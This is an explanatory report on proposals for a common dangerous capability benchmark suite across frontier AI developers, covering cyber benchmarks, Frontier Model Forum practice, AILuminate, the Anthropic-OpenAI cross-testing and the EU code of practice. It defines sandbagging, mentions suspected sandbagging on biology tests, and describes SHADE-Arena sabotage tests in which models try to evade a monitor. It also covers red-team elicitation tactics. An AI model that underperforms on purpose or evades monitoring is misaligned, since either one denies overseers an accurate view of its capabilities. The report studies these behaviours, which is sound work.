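# Proposals for a common dangerous capability benchmark suite across frontier AI developers

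## What dangerous capability evaluations measure and why developers' results do not compare

A dangerous capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, run these tests mainly in biology, chemistry, cyber operations and autonomous AI research. They use the results to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

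AI companies do most dangerous capability testing internally. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each use their own evaluation framework. Each developer also chooses its own tests, settings and risk levels, so two published results rarely measure the same thing. Industry bodies, government institutes, the European Union, researchers and Chinese organisations have responded with proposals for common tests, procedures or report formats. The most ambitious idea is a common suite, which is a fixed set of dangerous capability evaluations for testing several developers' models under the same rules.

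### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of evaluation is the knowledge benchmark, a set of questions with a marking scheme. Scale AI, a data company, built one called DualChem with a US government centre for AI standards. It has 600 chemistry questions, and a typical one concerns how to synthesise a protein, which can be done for good or bad ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 frontier models generally scored about 50%, and the best about 67%. Benchmarks like this are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a correct answer about a laboratory procedure does not show that the model can provide a procedure that works in the laboratory.

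In an agentic task, the model can use tools over many steps to reach a goal. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model receives the source code of a real program and a description of a bug, edits the code, and passes if the program's tests then succeed. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and records its answers.

Capture-the-flag exercises come from security competitions. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, on a deliberately weak practice system (such as a toy website with a guessable password), and the model wins by finding it. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose six member firms are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two weaknesses of the format in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The model is told exactly what to look for, unlike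 a real attacker. Its training data may also have included published solutions, a problem known as contamination.

A cyber range is a larger test, in which the model has to work its way through a simulated network of machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, a 32-step intrusion into an imitation corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Ranges are more realistic than single puzzles, though the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may not include defenders.

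In red-teaming, people with relevant expertise probe a model for weaknesses without a fixed script. In a harmless example, testers might tell a model to keep a password secret, then try to get it to reveal the password through role-play, flattery and repeated questions. Red-teaming is good at finding unexpected problems but poor at ranking models, because the outcome depends heavily on who does the probing and for how long.

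An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. Researchers give one group of volunteers the model and a second group only web search, then set both groups the same task, such as growing a yeast culture from a written protocol. Suppose 14 of 20 people succeed with the model and 9 of 20 without it. The measured uplift is 70% minus 45%, or 25 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +55 points, so the result is consistent with no uplift, and narrowing the interval would take many more volunteers.

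Evaluators can run most of these tests before or after a developer adds safeguards to a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on pre-deployment evaluations distinguishes maximal capability evaluations, which estimate the upper limit of what the model could do, from safeguard evaluations, which test what users can still get it to do once refusals and filters are in place. Finding the upper limit requires elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget used to get a model's best performance on a test.

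A capable model can score low because of poor elicitation or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by the model or by those who prepare it. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

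### From a score to a system card

A developer decides how to act on evaluation scores using its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework sets capability thresholds, the levels at which the developer must test the model further or protect it more strongly. Staff run the evaluations, experts weigh the results, and the company decides whether the model has reached a threshold. The developer then includes the results in the system card (some firms call it a model report), which it publishes with the model.

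In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that internal evaluations and expert assessments had led it to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which has these two main levels. OpenAI later announced that it would limit access to the model's most advanced cyber functions, beginning with a group of testers, and promised details of its testing in the system card at launch.

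For the successor models, the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the tests by the threshold they inform, with separate headings for evaluations of High biological capabilities, Critical biological capabilities, and "additional informational assessments". OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz also notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, which made him worry about sandbagging. He offers no proof, and scores alone could not show whether the models were sandbagging.

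Anthropic instead compares each model with others in its own range. It reported four cyber evaluations for Claude Sonnet 5 and gave the model protections similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because it is much weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 likewise relies on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Both methods are reasonable within one company, but readers cannot convert between the named level in an OpenAI card and the position in a product line in an Anthropic card.

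### The cyber benchmarks that developers cite

Developers' results should be easiest to compare on public benchmarks, since anyone can run them. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 cyber report lists nine public benchmarks that its member firms cite in model cards, system cards and technical reports.

| Benchmark | Member firms citing it |
|---|---|
| Cybench | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
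| CTIBench | Amazon |
| CyberMetric | Amazon |
| SECURE | Amazon |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | Anthropic |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Meta |
| SecBench | Microsoft |

Only Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are listed for more than one firm, and each is listed for three. Of the fifteen possible pairs among the six firms, nine have no benchmark in common. Amazon and OpenAI share none, and Microsoft shares none with any other firm. The overlap is even smaller without SWE-bench Verified, which measures the repair of ordinary software bugs and is only indirectly relevant to hacking.

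Cybench, the one security benchmark that several firms cite, is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran only 35 of them on Claude Mythos Preview, citing infrastructure constraints, and the model solved them all, according to *Section 3*, an online transcription of the cyber chapter in that model's system card. A firm that runs all 40 is therefore using a slightly different test. Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100%. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for it to tell them apart, and Anthropic considers it no longer informative enough about frontier models.

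The table supports only a modest claim, that the public cyber results these firms chose to cite overlap very little. The Forum calls the list non-comprehensive, and it covers only public benchmarks. A gap beside a firm's name does not mean that the firm never ran the test, and the appendix to the same report records capture-the-flag exercises by Google and OpenAI that do not appear in the table. Firms also change their tests quickly. OpenAI's comparison for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 used ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SRE-Bench and SEC-Bench Pro, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and none of these is among the Forum's nine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed no newer edition of the cyber report that month.

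### Tasks, procedures, reports and thresholds

Agreeing on a benchmark would solve only part of the problem. A proposal can standardize any of four things: the tasks that models attempt, the procedure for running them, the report of the results, and the threshold at which a result changes what the developer does. For example, two system-card entries could use the same tasks but differ in the other three.

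| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 capture-the-flag challenges | The same 40 challenges |
| Procedure | Safeguards off; success rate per single attempt, averaged over ten runs | Safeguards on; ten attempts at each challenge, and one success is enough |
| Report | "80%", with the number of attempts, the tools and the model version | "80%", with no further detail |
| Threshold | A score of 75% or more triggers stronger safeguards | No score triggers anything; an expert panel decides |

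Both cards give a score of 80%, but Developer A's model succeeds on 80% of single attempts, while Developer B's solves 80% of the challenges at least once in ten tries, which is a much easier standard. B's single-attempt rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 80%. It would be about 15% if the model had the same chance *p* of solving every challenge on each independent attempt, since 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.8 gives *p* ≈ 0.15. It would be 80%, the same as A's, if the model always solved 32 of the 40 challenges and never solved the other 8. Safeguards make the comparison harder still, since some of B's failures may be refusals by a model that could have solved the challenge.

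A reader of B's card cannot discover any of this because the card omits the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards. A common report format would show the difference in procedure but not remove it. A common procedure would make the two scores comparable, but A would still add safeguards at a score that does not require B to act. A common suite, as defined above, fixes the tasks and the procedure but leaves reports and thresholds to each developer unless its designers add rules for them.

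Commentators disagreed over whether Claude Mythos Preview was any better at cyber tasks than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to evaluators testing two different versions of Mythos Preview. Some had tested an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while others had tested a much stronger version from April. Several of the benchmarks were also near saturation, which hid the gap between the models.

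Starting conditions matter just as much. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI switched off cyber safeguards and ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route to compromise. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The institute plans to correct this and to test starting positions both inside and outside the network. Any comparison of these results with a later model's score on the corrected range will need to note the change.

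Using common tasks across developers is difficult in biology and chemistry, where a good test question can be an information hazard, meaning that publishing it might help someone cause harm. Some proposals therefore rely on a custodian, a body that holds restricted test items and runs them on developers' models without releasing the items. Keeping the items secret also helps prevent the Goodhart effect, in which a measure loses its meaning once developers optimise for it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave FedScoop a similar reason for keeping DualChem's data out of circulation, saying that models learn and overfit to tests that circulate widely.

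### Who would use comparable results

A regulator that places the same duty on several companies needs to know when two models are equally capable. If each company runs its own tests and sets its own threshold, the one with the laxest tests or the highest threshold has the lightest burden, and the regulator cannot easily tell whether companies differ in caution or in how they measure capability.

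Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, says that buyers who want to host an open-weight model on their own machines need to know it has reasonable alignment built in, because they cannot count on the developer's protections. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes him and adds that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan is trying to fill this gap with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks with private test items and reports on 78 models. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold against attack, so buyers can learn little from them about the underlying capability.

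Even a perfectly comparable score may not describe the product a buyer receives. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) audits how answers change with the mode of access and with web search. It argues that organisations relying on single accuracy figures cannot know whether the system their users have answers as accurately, or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently, as the version tested.

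Some developers need to understand competitors' results because they define dangerous uplift relative to what is already available. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, refers to help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", which can naturally be read to include a competitor's released model. A developer with such a threshold cannot determine how much its own model adds without knowing what the competitor's model can do, and it cannot learn that from a score on an unfamiliar test run with an undisclosed number of attempts.

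## What industry bodies have proposed

A developer that wants to compare its model with a competitor's could ask the competitor through an industry body they both belong to. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate, since its six members include most of the leading American developers. It has published at length on dangerous capability evaluations since 2024, but mainly to describe and refine what its members already do. A group of academics, a benchmarking consortium and two of the developers have tried to establish common testing more directly.

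### How the Forum's members assess a model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is the fullest account of its members' practice. It distinguishes three types of assessment (relative capability, bottleneck and threat simulation), which differ mainly in what the developer compares the model with.

In a relative capability assessment, the developer runs the same benchmarks on a new model and an older, already assessed model. For biology, these might be LAB-Bench, which has practical research tasks, and WMDP, which has questions about knowledge that a weapons-maker might want. The developer can then accept the risk if the new model is less capable than one it judged safe without safeguards, or if the new model is about as capable as a model with safeguards and receives similar protection. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 in this way.

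These comparisons use mostly automated benchmarks and take days, so they are often enough for models well short of the frontier. Developers may not need to do further work when a new model outscores the older one if both are far from a capability threshold. But small gains can add up. After five releases that each gain 3 points, the latest model is 15 points above the last one anyone examined closely. Developers can guard against this by deciding in advance how large a gain, or how long an interval, will trigger a fuller assessment.

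A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can supply a skill that experts think most would-be attackers lack. For laboratory technique, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory protocols. Developers usually compare the results with human expert performance, such as medical professionals' scores on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. As in other maximal capability evaluations, developers may use a version of the model with reduced safety restrictions. If a novice using the model still performs well below an expert, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains and that the risk before safeguards is low enough. The assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks.

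If the model overcomes every bottleneck that the experts can identify, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a threat simulation assessment, which covers a long stretch of an attack. In biology, this can be an uplift study in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for a sequence of pathogen-engineering tasks. In cyber, the developer can have the model find and exploit new vulnerabilities in test software without human guidance. The developer may conclude that the risk is low if the model is little help under realistic conditions, or if the implied increase in risk is small. Estimating that increase means combining the uplift with guesses about how many people might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges there is no consensus on how to do this.

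Common benchmarks are necessary only for relative assessments that compare a new model with another company's older model. Suppose Developer B has judged its model safe without safeguards, and the model scores 48% on a biology benchmark. Developer A's new model scores 45%, so A would like to conclude that its model is safe too. But if A's harness lowers its model's score by 5 points, the model would have scored 50% under B's conditions, and A could not draw that conclusion from the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum lists this problem among the method's limits, noting that developers may implement and score the same benchmark inconsistently, which complicates comparison unless they standardise carefully. It adds that there is often too little checking of whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

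A bottleneck assessment compares a model with human experts, so each developer can reach a conclusion alone. Common tests would still help, because two developers that choose different bottlenecks, or give their experts different amounts of time and reference material, could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. Experts can also choose the wrong bottleneck. A model that is poor at devising new biological threats may help in ways that nobody tested, and an attacker could combine two models that fail at different steps. Results also go out of date quickly, since a model that fails with today's tools may pass with later ones.

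A threat simulation has its own control group, so it does not need a common benchmark, although comparing two developers' studies would require similar tasks and volunteers. Such studies are too expensive to run on every model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that periodic studies could instead gauge risk across the field, with the results applied to representative models. Several companies could share one such trial, but the Forum does not propose this. Even a well-run trial imitates the threat imperfectly, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers have to find for themselves.

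The Forum also does not ask its members to settle on one method. It holds that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". It is cautious even about preregistration, in which evaluators write down their questions, protocol and scoring rules before they start, because evaluators often find flaws in the design only after testing begins. The designers of a common suite would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they would have to set the rules for several companies at once.

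### Shared practices without shared tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, was the Forum's first advice on the subject and drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts at member firms. It recommends involving specialists in the relevant field, testing the finished product as well as the underlying model, wording each question in several ways, and considering how much the model adds beyond a web search. It also suggests publishing some test items and hiding the rest, so that outside experts can judge the test but developers cannot train on all of it. Two firms could follow all of these recommendations and still have no test in common. Later publications cover how much detail to report and where to set capability thresholds.

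According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as potential attackers, and "capabilities of concern". These capabilities include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations and model autonomy. A firm might therefore learn that a competitor's model has a dangerous capability, but the agreement to share information does not create a common test.

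The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) comes closest to calling for shared tests. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and public tests of CBRN and advanced cyber capabilities are mostly in English. English-only testing may understate what a model can do when the relevant knowledge is mainly available in another language. Translating existing tests is a poor remedy, partly because a model that has seen the English items has an advantage on the translations. Writing new tests requires people who are fluent in the language and expert in the field, and export controls may restrict who can handle the items.

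That is a lot of work for each developer to repeat in every important language, so the July 2026 brief refers to "a growing need for shared multilingual evaluation infrastructure" with controlled access and protection against contamination. The Frontier Model Forum offers to work with others on the necessary benchmarks and considers government AI safety institutes natural partners, but it announces no project of its own.

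The Frontier Model Forum's list of publications up to 31 July 2026 includes no common suite, which suggests that the Forum has neither formally proposed nor run one. The list includes announcements of grants from the AI Safety Fund without details of the individual projects, so it is unclear whether the fund has paid for a shared test. The Forum supplies a shared vocabulary and general advice, while its members still write their own tests, run them (sometimes with outside help) and publish the results.

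### A consortium to assign the evaluators

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues wanted to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. They feared that if a licensing scheme let developers hire any accredited evaluator, the least demanding ones would attract the most customers and standards would fall. They also doubted that existing evaluators were independent. Of the six outside evaluators they listed in September 2023, they thought that only the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had a strong record of objective work, and that the others had close ties to the companies they tested.

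Under their proposal, a developer would apply to the consortium before training an advanced system. The consortium would classify the system as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by the amount of computing used in training. Fringe systems would be about as large as the previous generation's frontier systems. The consortium would assign a frontier system to evaluators accredited for particular risks, who would divide the testing among them. They would test and red-team the system repeatedly during training, and each would write a report recommending approval or rejection. If they found an unexpected dangerous capability, the consortium would alert other developers and evaluators, coordinate a response such as a pause in training, and update its standards.

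Evaluators would write and run the tests to the consortium's standards, and would also write the reports. The consortium would aim to be as open about its work as security allowed. Developers could join, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that members with a conflict of interest might have no part in decisions or in writing standards. The consortium might also fix the price of each kind of evaluation so that evaluators don't all specialise in the same risks, though the authors note that this could require an exception to US antitrust law.

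The proposal would set common qualifications for evaluators, common standards for their work and a common format for their reports, but it would not necessarily give every frontier system the same tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider diversity and redundancy the best protection while the science is immature, because several organisations testing in different ways are more likely to find an unexpected capability. This is a good argument for exploratory testing, but varied testing makes models harder to compare. If evaluators attack two models in different ways, a difference in the findings may reflect the evaluators rather than the models. The plan for fringe systems is closer to a common suite, since these systems would take tests that evaluators had already validated on the previous generation.

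The proposal left open how the consortium would be funded. Fees from developers might compromise its independence, and so might government subsidies that ministers could threaten to cut. One possible model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states contribute in line with their GDP but have one vote each. The proposal also acknowledged that the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of AISI, was already preparing for a large role in evaluation, and that a consortium might complement it. The plan of action begins with consultation, further research and workshops, so the consortium was still some way from being set up.

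### AILuminate, a working common test

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that also produces widely used benchmarks of AI training speed, has built an industry-wide safety test called AILuminate. A working group of companies, academics and civil society organisations develops it. In an April 2024 article for IEEE Spectrum, members of the group wrote that they hold open meetings, where they aim to make decisions by consensus. One of them, Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI, also co-wrote the 2023 consortium proposal.

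The group started small. Mattson (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, described a trial version for adults chatting in English, which had 13 hazard categories and tests for only 7 of them. Version 1.0 followed in December 2024 with 12 categories:

- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
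- non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy
- contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health or law

Each language has about 24,000 test prompts. MLCommons publishes half of them for practice and keeps the other half for the official test, much as the Forum's 2024 brief recommends. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that the models in the first round were tested without prior exposure to the test prompts or access to the software that marked their answers. That software is an ensemble of AI models tuned to recognise answers that break the benchmark's rules. Human marking would be far more expensive, often tens of dollars per answer according to IEEE Spectrum. At $20 each, marking 12,000 answers would cost $240,000 per system.

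Each system receives one of five grades, four of which depend on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons bases the reference system on good open models with at most 15 billion parameters. If the reference system broke the rules in 240 of its 12,000 answers, or 2%, the grades would be as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
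| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |

This makes the results easy to read and holds every system in a round to the same standard. But a system's grade could fall without any change in its answers if MLCommons adopted a reference with a lower violation rate. Comparisons over time therefore require the underlying violation rates or a fixed reference.

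Very little of AILuminate concerns dangerous capability. Only one of its twelve categories, indiscriminate weapons, is plainly about mass harm. Even there, it mainly tests propensity, meaning how readily a system gives a harmful answer, as MLCommons told AIwire (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). A system that refused every prompt would get the top grade however much knowledge of pathogens it had. Each safety test is also a single prompt and answer, so AILuminate cannot measure a long cyber operation. The Frontier Model Forum cites it as an example of multilingual safety work, but notes that many benchmarks in this area focus on harms such as toxicity, hate speech and child safety and give limited coverage to advanced cyber or CBRN risks.

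MLCommons now has a group developing tests for AI agents. It has also released a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's safety deteriorates under attack. For benchmarks still in development, its policy is to focus on open-weight models and publish the results without naming the models.

AILuminate is useful evidence for anyone planning a common suite. A working group with industry members writes the standard, and MLCommons runs the official test with hidden prompts and publishes grades for named systems. The same arrangement could be used for biology instead of toxicity, but a dangerous capability suite would need much longer tasks, better elicitation and stricter security for the test items.

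### Two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. Both also relaxed some of the external safety filters that would otherwise have interfered with the tests.

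Like AILuminate, the exercise dealt mainly with propensities, such as flattering users or cooperating with misuse. Anthropic's closest test to a dangerous capability evaluation was SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a harmless task and a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one. Claude models succeeded at sabotage considerably more often than OpenAI's. But Anthropic's harness did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have particularly disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how well the models could use the test's tools, rather than to any special skill at evading oversight.

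Other tests had similar problems. Anthropic used a simple text-only harness built and optimised for Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the programming interface that Anthropic's testing software best supported.

OpenAI's tests could mislead in the opposite direction. For one set of conversations, red-teamers had looked for prompts that made particular models ignore their instructions, and OpenAI (2025) replayed them to other models, including Claude. Since OpenAI had designed this set to find weaknesses in its own models, a good score for Claude might only mean that Claude had different weaknesses. OpenAI also left out one type of test because the two companies structure developers' instructions to their models differently.

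The ranking of the models changed with the test. Overall, Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations. In thousands of conversations that Anthropic simulated, o3 was roughly as cautious about misuse as Claude Sonnet 4 and more cautious than Claude Opus 4. But when Anthropic let an automated auditor search more freely for problems, o3 did no better than the Claude models. Neither company claimed that the comparison was precise. The exercise was more useful for finding blind spots, because each company's models faced scenarios that its own staff had not designed.

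Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organisation and often require expertise in unfamiliar models. They think openly releasing test materials is easier to scale. Open release is reasonable for tests of flattery or of sabotage in fictional workplaces, but it would be unsafe for many biology and chemistry items. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but thought more standardised evaluation software would make future rounds easier. It considered independent evaluators such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), particularly valuable in this area.

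## What the European Union's code of practice requires of evaluations and reports

The European Union has legal powers that industry bodies lack, and its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security, and could spread at scale through products built on the model.

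A code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is one of its three chapters and contains the rules on dangerous capabilities. It covers processes and reports in detail but does not require any specific test.

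### Who signs and which risks they must assess

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. However, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

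The Commission lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members are on the list, and Meta is the exception. The safety chapter matters only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk. They must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
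- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

Autonomous AI research comes under loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or concentration of power.

### Quality rules for evaluations

For each systemic risk, signatories must run model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". They can use question sets, agentic tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies or other methods, as long as they include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Quick automated checks during development can be less rigorous, but the full assessment before release must meet the standards in Appendix 3.

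Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test setting. A signatory might show this with large samples, repeated runs and precautions against contamination. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, so it helps to document how the test differs from the real world. A reproducible evaluation gives consistent results when other people repeat it with the same data, code and conditions.

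The elicitation rules are more demanding. Signatories must try to prevent both weak elicitation and sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant attackers could manage, and the tools and harness they test with must at least match those the model is likely to have in use. If a criminal group could plausibly give a model hacking tools and let it try a task 50 times, a signatory that allowed one attempt without tools would probably fall short.

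Evaluators also need relevant expertise, enough computing power and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. This period of about four weeks is twice the Frontier Model Forum's upper estimate for a bottleneck assessment, but it includes time to design and debug the tests.

These rules would help in the earlier example, where Developers A and B both report 80% on the same 40 hacking challenges. B left its safeguards on, so it would also have to measure what the model can do when fully elicited. B would have to tell the regulator how it ran and scored the test, which should reveal that it allowed ten attempts. But B would not have to use the same number of attempts as A, or even the same challenges.

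| | What signatories have in common | What each signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four risks to assess, plus any others they identify | The tests for each risk |
| Procedure | Standards for validity, elicitation, staffing and time | The harness, tools, number of attempts and scoring |
| Report | Required contents and deadlines | The layout and much of the public version |
| Threshold | For each of the four risks, at least one measurable tier that the model has not reached | Where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable |

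Signatories acknowledge that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient, but the Code does not require them to share either. They may also be able to rely on international standards that address the same matters, so a sufficiently detailed standard could make procedures more uniform without a change to the Code.

### Outside evaluators

Both the signatory's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its own conclusions. The signatory must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without express permission, which helps evaluators keep their test items private.

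A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one it can use as a reference, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exemption, it must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the rule most in the areas with the fewest qualified evaluators.

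The signatory chooses the evaluator and has to explain its choice to the regulator, so it could still choose a lenient one, a risk that worried Gruetzemacher and colleagues. In July 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, proposed a partial remedy to experts from 19 organisations: a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts responded positively but raised some questions and concerns, and that the AI Office's views may still change. Scoring could exclude weak or dependent evaluators, but two good evaluators might still use different tests.

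After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator with access to several signatories' models could run a common suite of private tests on all of them. But each signatory sets its own criteria for selecting evaluators, so the evaluator would have to qualify separately with each one.

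### The report to the AI Office

A signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases a model. This is a separate document from the public system card. It explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, what would change that conclusion and how it decided to proceed. It also includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks
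- the tasks, the scoring and how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities
- comparisons with human performance, where applicable, and across model versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from outside evaluators

The samples are a useful check on the reported score. Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of hacking tasks, and it fails three of the five sampled runs because a tool crashed. Five runs are too few to estimate how often crashes cause failures, but they are enough to make a regulator suspicious of the score, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

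The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. The signatory must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards. The AI Office may therefore be able to tell that two companies' scores are not comparable when buyers and competitors cannot.

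The Code's safety chapter lists what reports must contain but, unlike the transparency chapter, has no form for providers to fill in, so two complete reports could present their results very differently. Researchers have proposed more detailed reporting standards that could fill this gap.

### When a model is "similarly safe"

The Code depends most on comparable tests in its exemption for similarly safe models. The exemption applies separately to each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. The signatory does not have to obtain outside evaluation before release, give independent evaluators access afterwards or publish a summary of the report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates.

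The signatory first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model whose risks were found acceptable in the full assessment and for which a report has been sent to the AI Office, or one released before the Code was published. The signatory must have sufficient visibility into its design, capabilities and safeguards, and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

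- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks.
- No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

Small gains in capability do not count if they cause no material increase in risk.

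Now suppose that Developer A wants to use Developer B's model as its reference for biological risk. A's model scored 61% on public benchmark X, and B's scored 52% on private benchmark Y. These figures are no help, because X may simply be the easier test. But if both models take both tests under the same conditions, A might get these results:

| | A's new model | B's reference model | Is A's score no higher? |
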